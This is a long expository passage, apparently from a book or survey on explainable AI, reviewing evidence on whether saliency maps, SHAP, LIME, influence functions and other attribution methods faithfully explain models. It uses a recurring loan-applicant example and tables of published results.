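A heatmap that explains a model should change if the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tests this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, all at once, one layer after another until no trained weights remain, or in a single layer while keeping the rest. For a model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, scores given by the slopes are w₁ and w₂, so new weights give new scores. A second test compares the heatmaps of a network trained on the correct labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels.

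Guided backpropagation, a variant of the saliency map, failed these tests, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that their heatmaps did not depend on the model's parameters or training data, although both methods had done well on other measures. Similarly, a program that traces the edges in a photograph could draw a plausible outline of a bird without using any model, but the outline couldn't help a developer find a fault in the model.

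When a test checks whether a feature attribution changes with the network's weights, passing is weaker evidence than failing. A program that scrambled the weights and displayed the result as a heatmap would pass without explaining anything, because the heatmap would change whenever the weights did.

The results also depend on the images. In a photograph of a single object, heatmaps for a trained and an untrained network may look similar because there is only one thing to outline. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A faithful heatmap should highlight a different object for each network. Ordinary and guided backpropagation both passed this check, so it gave no reason to prefer either.

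These two-object pictures are an example of a planted cue, a feature that researchers add to the data so that they know what determines the label, as is the red square that Bacha and George added to pictures of sheep. A planted cue comes closest to an answer key, but researchers must check that the trained model relies on it and allow for other features that help the model use it. Suppose the label depends on how bright an object is, and the lighting varies at random between photographs. A good model would compare the object with the background. A faithful attribution would then give the background credit, but the test would count this as a mistake because the background alone contains no information about the label. Even a method that passes may do worse on ordinary photographs, where the cues are less obvious than a red square.

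### When methods disagree

With no known correct attributions to check against, many data scientists run several methods and compare the results. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same output, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Nearly all of them thought that the sizes of scores from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs instead. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

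Krishna and colleagues defined six measures based on these complaints. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Others also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign or both. For example, Ana's top two features, in order, are postcode and debt with the all-one baseline, and income and postcode when we average over eight baselines. Feature agreement is 1/2 because only postcode is in both lists. Rank agreement is 0 because postcode is first in one list and second in the other. Sign agreement is 1/2 because postcode's attribution is negative in both.

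They then applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods to models for four datasets. For a neural network trained on seven features of 4,937 criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated feature rankings. Disagreement was stronger on the German credit data, which has 20 features. For a model that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. In photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP largely agreed about superpixels, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 over individual pixels.

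Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the defendants' data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with slopes multiplied by feature values, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, while the second measures how much the feature contributed compared with a baseline. Both values for Ana's postcode, a slope of 0.2 and a contribution of 0, are therefore correct.

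Practitioners still have to choose an explanation when methods disagree. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions about defendants. When participants saw disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the pairs that included it, and slopes multiplied by feature values in 7% of the pairs that included them. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition, which tests plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven followed personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and only two suggested using a measure such as fidelity.

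*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. Data scientists would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree because they make the same mistake. Training for agreement also changes the model, so it doesn't show which explanation of the original model was right.

### The impossibility theorem

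*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on what anyone can infer from an attribution. The theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of simpler models, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those models. The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition neural networks easily meet.

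An example with one feature is enough to show the main idea. Suppose an applicant's income is 1, the baseline income is 0, and two models give the following outputs.

| Income | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Completeness requires income's score to be 0.5 in both models, because the output is 0.5 at an income of 1 and 0 at the baseline. But a small raise would increase model A's output and reduce model B's. Someone who sees only the score can't tell the models apart, so they answer "a raise would help" with the same probability p for each. They are right about model A with probability p and about model B with probability 1 − p, so their average accuracy is 1/2, the same as tossing a coin.

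With more features, the same construction works for each feature separately because of linearity. The result holds for any rule that turns attributions into answers, including one that uses all the scores together. It applies to questions such as whether the model is sensitive to a feature and whether a particular change would raise the output.

This is a statement about the worst case. An attribution by itself gives no guarantee, so the user needs some further knowledge of the model. SHAP doesn't necessarily mislead people half the time in practice, since the models developers train may rarely behave like model B.

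The user can get that knowledge in several ways. If the user knows that the model is linear, the scores determine the effect of a change. A gradient, which isn't a complete attribution, gives the direction of the effect for a small enough change. The user can also run the model again, and can distinguish model A from model B with one query at an income of 1.1. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know and then evaluating the model repeatedly to find out, which can work better than more complicated attribution methods.

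The theorem assumes features with more than two possible values, and the loan model has only yes-or-no features, but Ana can be misled in the same way. Her postcode gets an attribution of 0 with the all-zero baseline, although changing it would add 0.2 to her score. A model without the postcode term, 0.2 + 0.3·income + 0.1·debt, also gives her a score of 0.5 and attributions of 0.3, 0 and 0, but in that model changing her postcode would add nothing. An attribution of 0 therefore doesn't show that the model ignores a feature. Ana could tell the two models apart by entering the favoured postcode in her application, since the original would return 0.7 and the other 0.5.

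*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising, because it relies on models too complicated for a list of scores to summarise. The paper gives its own impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups of features together. For Ben, the group "income and postcode" would get 0.5, with no need to divide the 0.2 that appears only when he has both, but he would no longer learn how much his postcode mattered. *Sum-of-Parts* also says that Bilodeau and colleagues offer no alternative, though they do advise querying the model.

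*The Attribution Impossibility*, a more recent preprint by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), claims that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that one closely tracks another. In the car example, one training run might produce a model that relies on income and the next a model that relies on cars, so the order of the two features could depend on chance. The preprint proposes averaging SHAP values over many models. The average would probably be more stable, but it would describe all of those models, and only one of them refused Ana. The researchers checked 305 theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Lean can confirm that the theorems follow from their definitions, but people still have to judge whether those definitions capture what they mean by a faithful ranking.

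### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

Rudin's 2019 argument for readable models goes further than any of these tests. If an explanation matched a model's outputs for every input, people could use the explanation and discard the model, so an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are. Rudin concludes that decisions such as bail should rely on models that people can read directly.

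The argument is strongest against surrogates, which are meant to imitate a model, and weaker against explanations with narrower aims. For example, "With a favoured postcode, you would have scored 0.7" is true of the loan model even though it describes only one of the eight possible applicants, so an explanation can be incomplete without being false. This reply fits Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to ask how much an explanation differs from the model, and on which inputs.

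True but incomplete explanations can still mislead, for instance if the lender chooses a baseline that hides the effect of postcode. Sarpong and Commey also report that people can manipulate models to produce misleading attributions. Ana can't rule out either possibility from the explanation alone, so the reply only partly answers Rudin's worry.

Another objection is that readable models are less accurate. Krishna and colleagues say this is why people are interested in post-hoc explanation, but their own models provide little evidence of a gap in accuracy.

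| Model | Accuracy, criminal defendants | Accuracy, German credit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 74% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 83% | 69% |
| Random forest | 82% | 75% |
| Neural network | 84% | 70% |

Logistic regression, the most readable of the four, tied for first place on one dataset and came one percentage point behind the leader on the other, a difference of two applicants out of 200. Explanation methods disagreed about it no more than they did about the neural network. Following Rudin's advice may therefore sacrifice little or no accuracy on tables with a few dozen features, the usual form of credit data, though two small datasets are too little evidence to say this is always true. Her advice is much harder to follow for photographs and long texts, because no one has a model that performs as well as the best neural networks and is simple enough for a person to work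 through by hand.

### Metamorphic tests of SHAP and LIME

Software engineers use metamorphic testing when they don't know a program's correct output. They check whether its outputs for related inputs are consistent with each other. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, applied this to SHAP and LIME. They trained 85 models to predict California house prices from eight features, and another 85 to predict the quality of red wines from 11 chemical measurements. For each task they kept a Rashomon set, which is a group of models with similar accuracy. It included every model whose error was within 15% of the best model's, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine.

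They then shifted features by a fixed amount in 50 test inputs and checked five relations they expected to hold. The table shows how often each failed.

| Expected relation | SHAP, houses | LIME, houses | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature changes the output more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models have the same top feature, shifting it moves both outputs in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
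| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
| Shifting a feature with a score near zero has little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Across all features, the rank correlation between a feature's score and the effect of shifting it was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on the housing data, and about 0.3 for both on the wine data, compared with roughly 0 for random scores. Attributions were a reasonable guide to which feature mattered most, but a poor guide to how much more it mattered than the next one. About three in ten of the features that looked irrelevant did matter.

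Some of these failures would occur even if the attribution were perfect. Suppose a model's output is 2a + b, and both features average 0. For an input with a = 0 and b = 1, SHAP scores a as 0 and b as 1. These scores correctly explain why the output is 1 above average. Yet increasing a by 1 adds 2 to the output, twice as much as increasing b by 1. The scores would violate the first, fourth and fifth relations in the table because SHAP compares an input with an average, while the test measures sensitivity to a further change. Spieker and colleagues likewise say that a violation calls for more analysis and doesn't necessarily mean the method has failed. They also note that shifting a feature can produce unrealistic inputs, as deletion does.

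The third relation failed most often, but it applied to only 3% to 12% of the pairs of models, except with LIME on the wine data, where it applied to almost none. In that case, LIME ranked the same feature highest for nearly every model and test input. The experiment doesn't show whether one measurement really dominates the prediction of wine quality or LIME misses differences between the models.

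### SHAP inside a language model

The features in an attribution can also be parts of a network's internal state. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP on directions that a sparse autoencoder found in one layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using these directions as inputs. They then used SHAP and other methods to score how much each direction contributed to the classifiers' outputs.

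To measure the directions' effects, they strengthened one direction at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how far this shifted the model's preference between the words "wonderful" and "awful". They then compared the scores with the effects for 116 directions. The importance measure is the correlation between the sizes of the scores and effects. The direction measure is the correlation with signs included, so it shows whether the scores predict which way the output will move.

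| Classifier | Method | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | The classifier's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Small neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Small neural network | Slope times the gap from baseline | 0.20 | −0.03 |

SHAP was moderately faithful about importance but not about direction. Its importance results remained statistically reliable after a correction for the number of tests, while none of its direction results did. When the researchers repeated the experiment with random sets of 20 directions, no result remained statistically reliable after the correction.

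For the small neural network, the three attribution methods agreed with each other much better than with the measured effects. The correlations between the methods' scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Their agreement was therefore little reason to trust them.

The way the test used SHAP partly explains the poor result for direction. The scores in the table are averages over 2,000 sentences. For the linear classifier, each average equals the direction's weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activation in those sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference and its sign are largely due to chance. The weights alone had a correlation of 0.41. A separate test on 100 sentences avoided the averaging by using SHAP scores for individual sentences, counting only the directions active in each. These scores correlated positively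 but weakly with the signed effects, at 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the small network.

Another limitation is that the SHAP scores describe the two classifiers, while the researchers measured effects on GPT-2's own choice of words. A score could be entirely faithful to a classifier but fail to predict the effect on GPT-2, if the two models rely on different directions. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design deliberately, because people who study such directions want to understand the language model. But the experiment can't show how much of the failure is due to SHAP and how much to the classifiers, and it covers only one layer of one small model on one task.

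They also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed, either adding a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence or deleting a sentence's only emotional word. They then tested how often a direction whose activation had changed scored higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. SHAP's rate was 79% for the added clauses but only 52% for the deleted words, although GPT-2's preference moved the expected way in 77% of the deletions. They suggest that deleting a word changes many directions slightly, so no single one stands out.

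## Whether data attributions are faithful

Every deletion test of a feature attribution depends on a baseline, because a deleted pixel has to be replaced with something. A training example can be removed without a replacement, so a lender can leave a loan out of its data, retrain the model and see what score Ana gets. ROAR also retrains, but it uses the new model to judge an explanation of the old one. A leave-one-out effect is the difference between the old model and the new one, so retraining measures the quantity that the attribution is meant to estimate.

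### Comparing scores with retrained models

The most direct test is to remove each example in turn, retrain the model, and correlate the true changes in its output with the estimated ones. The results below are for a model that predicts the mean of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30.

| Number removed | True change in the prediction | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2 | +1.6 |
| 4 | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| 6 | +1 | +0.8 |
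| 8 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| 30 | −5 | −4 |

Each estimate is four fifths of the true change, so the correlation is 1. Correlation measures whether the scores are in the right proportion to each other, but not whether they are the right size.

Single examples usually have tiny effects, so many researchers remove groups instead. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which comes from the TRAK paper, is the standard measure. As with datamodels, the researcher trains a model on each of many random subsets of the data and records its output. The researcher also adds up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset to predict that output. The LDS is the rank correlation between the two lists:

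LDS = Spearman(predicted outputs, actual outputs)

A Spearman correlation uses only the order of the values. It is 1 if both lists put the subsets in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The researcher can use the same retrained models to test every output of interest.

The influence estimates correctly rank the ten means we get by removing each possible pair of numbers from the mean model, so the LDS is 1. But they predict a mean of 6.4 without the 8 and the 30, when the true mean is 4. A high LDS is therefore good evidence that some loans mattered more to Ana's score than others, but not that removing four particular loans would have reversed her refusal.

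These tests require a lot of computation. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 270 models with different sentences removed from the training data, which took about 5,700 GPU hours even though each model had only 67 million parameters. Many papers use a test that needs less computation, such as checking whether the scores pick out examples that the researchers deliberately mislabelled. Finding mislabelled examples is useful, but they tend to have large gradients, so a method can find them without correctly identifying which examples influenced any particular output.

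### Differences between training runs

A second difficulty is that training on the same data can give different results by chance. Suppose a lender uses a neural network, and Ana's score has a standard deviation of 0.02 across training runs. If removing a certain loan raises her average score by 0.001, comparing one run with the loan to one run without it would mostly measure random variation. The lender would need about 3,200 runs with the loan and 3,200 without it before the difference reached twice its standard error.

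Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that this accounts for many of the poor results in leave-one-out tests. A weak correlation may mean that the true effects are too noisy to measure, even if the estimates are good. They propose to treat each training run as a random draw and to define influence as a difference between two distributions:

influence of z = Δ(outputs of runs with z, outputs of runs without z)

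Δ can be any measure of difference. The difference between the averages gives the usual kind of influence, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues interpret the LDS as a test of that kind of influence. Other measures can detect effects that don't change the average. For example, suppose every run with a certain loan gives Ana 0.5, while half the runs without it give her 0.4 and half give her 0.6. The average is 0.5 either way, but without the loan she would have an even chance of approval.

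In a similar case from their experiments, a simple regression task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions far more variable. This second point changed the distribution of predictions the most, but it would have ranked lower if points were ranked by their effect on the average.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give influence functions a better justification. The usual derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point. They prove that unrolling the training run gives the same answer as the influence function, except in flat directions, if training runs long enough with suitably shrinking steps and settles at any low point. In a task that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two answers reached about 90% late in training. The networks were small,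 though, and developers of language models usually stop before training has settled.

The distributional view changes the question as well as the test. Ana was refused by one particular model, and a statement about the average run can be wrong about that model. MAGIC avoids this problem by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data. Dai and colleagues also fixed both in their retraining tests.

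### What influence functions estimate

In 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi reported that influence estimates for deep networks were fragile. How well the estimates matched the results of retraining depended on the network's width and depth, the penalty on large weights, the method of approximating the inverse Hessian, and the test example. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), by Grosse and colleagues, lists three further papers with similar findings.

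In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that influence estimates matched retraining well for logistic regression but poorly for a neural network. They divided the gap into five parts to investigate where it comes from.

| Part of the gap | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Warm start | The formula describes a small move away from the trained parameters, but retraining begins from random ones and may end at a different low point |
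| Proximity | Damping keeps the estimate close to the trained parameters |
| Non-convergence | If training stopped early, retraining to the end also adds the effect of training for longer |
| Linearisation | The formula extends a straight line where the true path is a curve |
| Solver error | Programs only approximate the calculation with the inverse Hessian |

The first three parts accounted for most of the gap. For most networks, the last two were at least ten times smaller.

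If a model has not converged, comparing it with one retrained without an example can misrepresent that example's effect. In the mean model, suppose training stops when the prediction is 8 instead of 10. Training to the end without the 30 gives 5, a change of −3. But training to the end with the 30 would have raised the prediction from 8 to 10, so the −3 combines +2 from longer training with −5 from removing the 30. Bae and colleagues argue that the +2 is a nuisance to anyone who wants to know what the 30 did.

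They then identify a quantity that influence functions estimate well, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It consists of the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n)·Σ D(θ, zᵢ) − (1/n)·L(z, θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ stands for the parameters at which training stopped. D(θ, zᵢ) measures how far the output for training example zᵢ has moved from its old value. For a squared loss, D is the squared difference between the new output and the old one. The second term rewards a larger loss on z, and the third is the damping, which penalises large changes to the parameters. The PBRF therefore describes a finished model that does worse on one example while keeping its other outputs as they were.

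For the mean model trained to the end with no damping, the PBRF is 5, the same value that retraining without the 30 gives. If training stops when the model's value is 8, the PBRF is 2.5, a change of −5.5. The influence formula estimates a change of −4.4, again four fifths of the PBRF's change, while retraining gives a change of −3.

This account has become standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work on the internals of AI models, presents the PBRF as a remedy for the unrealistic assumptions of the original formula. But the PBRF defends influence functions by changing what they are supposed to estimate. Bae and colleagues make a good case that it is enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples, but a lender needs more than that to tell Ana what would have happened if it had never made certain loans. The distinction makes no difference for her lender's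 least-squares model, but for a neural network, only retraining can support such a claim.

### Errors in methods that follow the training run

Methods that follow the training run, such as TracIn and SOURCE, also have errors, which Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measure in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* The largest avoidable error comes from how these methods treat the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into training steps. Existing methods assume plain gradient steps, but most developers use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter.

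Deng and colleagues adapted an unrolling method to follow AdamW's actual steps. To test it, they dropped an example from a single training step, let the rest of the run proceed as before, and measured the change in loss. The table shows the rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects for some of their models. The learning rate is the size of the training steps.

| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain steps | Following AdamW |
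|---|---|---|---|
| Image network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Image network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction helped in all twelve comparisons. In the first row, however, the correlation rose several-fold but remained close to zero. Most of the remaining error comes from approximating a curved path with a straight line. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps remaining, so the scores are least reliable for examples used early in training. The test also provides little information about examples used many times, since it removes an example from only one step.

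Different kinds of attribution method also give different rankings. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. Some of the methods compare gradients, and only these estimate the effect of training on an example. Others compare a model's internal states, the outputs of a separate embedding model, or the words that two texts share. Methods of the same kind agreed moderately well. Agreement between kinds was low and depended on the task, but it was similar across models, so the disagreement isn't just noise. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the kinds capture different notions of influence.

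### Searching for sentences that taught a property

Researchers can also test attribution by controlling what a model could have learned from. In the most thorough such test, Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and removed every sentence that had it from the training text. They trained one model on the full text and another on the filtered text. They then took test cases that only the first model got right and checked whether influence functions traced them back to the removed sentences.

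The GPT-2-type models were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammatical test paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one. Tests of facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of, paired the right answer with wrong ones. For these, the researchers trained another model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. In samples of about 5 million sentences, they ranked each sentence by its influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one. The table shows the largest share of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the property, for the models with the most training text.

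| Property | Correct and incorrect versions | Top-ten sentences with the property |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% |
| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
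| Facts, general text | Right answer / wrong answer | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Right answer / wrong answer | 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts. A plain comparison of gradients was the weakest throughout.

The researchers ran the same tests with BM25, a keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It found reflexives perfectly, presumably because every sentence with a reflexive contains a word like "himself". It matched the best influence method on questions and did worse on the rest. Its weaker result on facts was partly an artefact of the ranking. When two versions differ only in "France" and "Germany", subtracting their keyword scores leaves only the effect of those two words. BM25 did much better when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct version alone.

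That second ranking is also the realistic one, because someone explaining a model's answer doesn't usually have a matching wrong answer. Influence functions performed almost as well with it for facts, questions and "there" sentences. The correct sentence alone was not enough for reflexives and words that need a negative.

Most of the other top-ranked sentences for grammar were somehow related to the pattern. For "the boy hurt himself", "the boy hurt his knee" could help, since it also links a pronoun to the subject. The results for facts are harder to interpret. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten named only one of the two entities in the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% named both. An overlapping 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame these fragments on their own scaling of the gradients, which gives a single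 name more weight in a very short text.

The correct answers for facts are also less certain than those for grammar. Removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points, which left 52 usable facts for the general text and 261 for Wikipedia. For all but the most common names, the researchers removed sentences that mentioned one or both entities, but they counted only those that mentioned both as correct. The experiment therefore can't show which kind of sentence the model needed.

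The study also used only models that are small by current standards and share one architecture. The filters missed some sentences, and the researchers trained with a single random seed. They also trained each filtered model on its data in a different order from the full model, so some of the differences between the filtered and full models may be due to chance.

### Tracing facts in other studies

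Attribution methods have had similar trouble tracing facts to their sources in larger models. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that BM25 was better than TrackStar at retrieving texts that state a given fact. Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and found a document supporting the fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

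In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function, so that the model could learn each fact only from that fact's documents. They measured recall, the share of a fact's N source documents that appeared in the top N of each attribution method's ranking. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced TRAK's recall almost to zero. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a distinctive name.

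Yu and colleagues trace the failures partly to the loss. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) · gradient of the log-odds loss

where the log-odds loss is −log(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.99, the usual gradient is only a hundredth of the other one. The token that states the fact may therefore count for almost nothing once the model has learned it well. Averaging over the whole document dilutes its score further.

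They tried two remedies, the log-odds loss and counting only a document's ten highest-scoring tokens. With 50 documents per fact and misleading documents present, a plain gradient comparison had a recall of 0.01. Counting only the top tokens raised it to 0.30, the log-odds loss to 0.35, and both together to 1. The invented facts have one-word answers, which suits counting only the top tokens. But the log-odds loss also improved the results of retraining tests on an existing set of real facts, by up to 4.9 times. Some of the earlier failures therefore came from how researchers computed the scores, not from the idea of influence.

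Keyword search has its own weakness, since it depends on shared words. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, wrote 3,537 encyclopaedia articles about things that don't exist and trained nine language models on them. They asked the models questions both plainly and in disguise, for instance inside a role-play or surrounded by irrelevant text. The collection also contained decoys that kept an article's topic and much of its wording but changed or left out the answer. The best of eleven text-search methods placed a true source in its top ten for 37.3% of questions on average. A ranking model that Li and colleagues trained for this task reached 52.2%.

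The study did not test influence functions, and its ranking model learned from answers whose sources were already known. Nobody has a record of which training data an ordinary chatbot's answers came from. The study shows that resemblance is an unreliable guide to an answer's source, but it did not test whether removing a source would change the answer.

### Influential but not obviously relevant

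When an attribution method ranks a training sentence highly and a reader can't see why, either the ranking is wrong or the sentence affected what the model learned in a way that isn't apparent from its text. Retraining the model without the sentence can show which explanation is correct.

Dai and colleagues ran this experiment for 15 grammatical patterns. For each, they set aside the sentences that contained the pattern and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the training text. They retrained without these 60,000 sentences and, for comparison, without 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and similar word frequencies. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones, for every pattern in all five of their original models. The average extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, depending on the pattern, with a median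 of about 12.

Removing the sentences chosen for one pattern lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that pattern and 0.3 points on other patterns, so the sentences were not simply useful for English in general. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less. Many of the influential sentences had part of the pattern's structure. For example, one test required the model to match "themselves" with a subject that contained a relative clause. The influential sentence "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" has the reflexive and the subject, but no relative clause.

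For grammar, then, the attributions were right about many of the puzzling sentences. But the evidence comes from groups of 60,000 sentences, and it doesn't show that any single sentence mattered or that the scores predict how much accuracy will fall. The largest losses mostly occurred on patterns that the models had barely learned. The result also doesn't carry over to facts. Sentences that mention only Paris may well teach a model which answers are likely, but the fragment about Buenos Aires looks like an error, since gradient scaling explains its high rank.

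Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) had less success with removal in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They looked for the fine-tuning examples that led four language models to decline unanswerable questions. One influential example asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and its answer explained that she is fictional. The researchers selected 2.5% of the examples and either deleted them or doubled their weight. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of what the scores predicted.

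The researchers then kept the same questions but rewrote the answers, either to decline or to attempt a reply. This changed the models' behaviour strongly in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. The examples selected by the ranking were therefore good places to intervene. But an influence score is meant to predict the effect of giving an example more or less weight, and that prediction failed. This result may satisfy a developer who wants to change a model, but it should not satisfy someone who wants to know why the model behaves as it does.

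The two studies' results may differ because Dai and colleagues trained small models from scratch, so the removed sentences were among the few sources of the pattern. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already learned from far more text, and deleting fine-tuning examples cannot undo that earlier learning.

### Choosing a few examples to show

A test of a complete ranking doesn't cover the handful of examples that a user sees. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, measured what selection does to an explanation. They took between 1 and 25 training examples and tried to reconstruct the gradient of the model's output as a weighted average of the examples' gradients. Their score is

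size of the output's gradient² / size of the reconstruction error²

with both parts averaged over many outputs. A score below 1 means that the examples are worse than nothing, because a reconstruction of all zeros would have scored exactly 1.

Suppose the output's gradient is (1, 1). Two examples with the gradient (1, 0) leave an error of (0, 1) and score 2. Replacing one of them with an example whose gradient is (0, 1) changes the error to (0.5, 0.5) and raises the score to 4, because the new example supplies the second component, which the other lacks. A single outlier with the gradient (10, 0) scores 0.02.

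By this measure, common ways of selecting examples, such as taking those with the highest scores, often did worse than choosing at random. Near-duplicates and outliers tend to rank near the top. Schoenegger and Roth did better with a method that starts from the 100 most influential examples and picks a few that together represent the rest.

Their measure is itself biased because the weights must add up to 1, so an example with the gradient (10, 10) would score badly even though the gradient points in exactly the right direction. They checked the measure by training the models for one more step on the selected examples, and found it could predict whether a selection supported the model's original answer. This test provides much weaker evidence than retraining from the start would.

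Showing Ana only the five loans that count most towards her refusal could mislead her even if every score were correct. Those loans would all belong to borrowers with her features who failed to repay. She might conclude that people like her don't repay, although the model gives them an even chance of repaying and the loans of those who did repay count just as much in her favour.

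## Whether explanations help people

Ana could draw a false conclusion from five correct influence scores, so a faithful explanation can still mislead the person who reads it. Researchers test whether explanations are useful by giving them to people and recording what those people say or do. The results depend heavily on what the researchers record.

### Measures of usefulness

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What it misses |
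|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | People rate how much they trust the model | Whether the model deserves it |
| Stated understanding | People rate how well they understand the model | Whether they are right |
| Predicting the model | People guess the model's output for new cases | Whether the output is correct |
| Decision accuracy | Researchers compare people's decisions with the truth | Whether people used their judgement or copied the model |
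| Appropriate reliance | Researchers count how often people follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong | Decisions for which nobody knows the right answer |

A loan officer who has studied the formula can predict that the model will refuse Ana a loan. This shows that he understands the model, but it doesn't help him judge whether she would repay.

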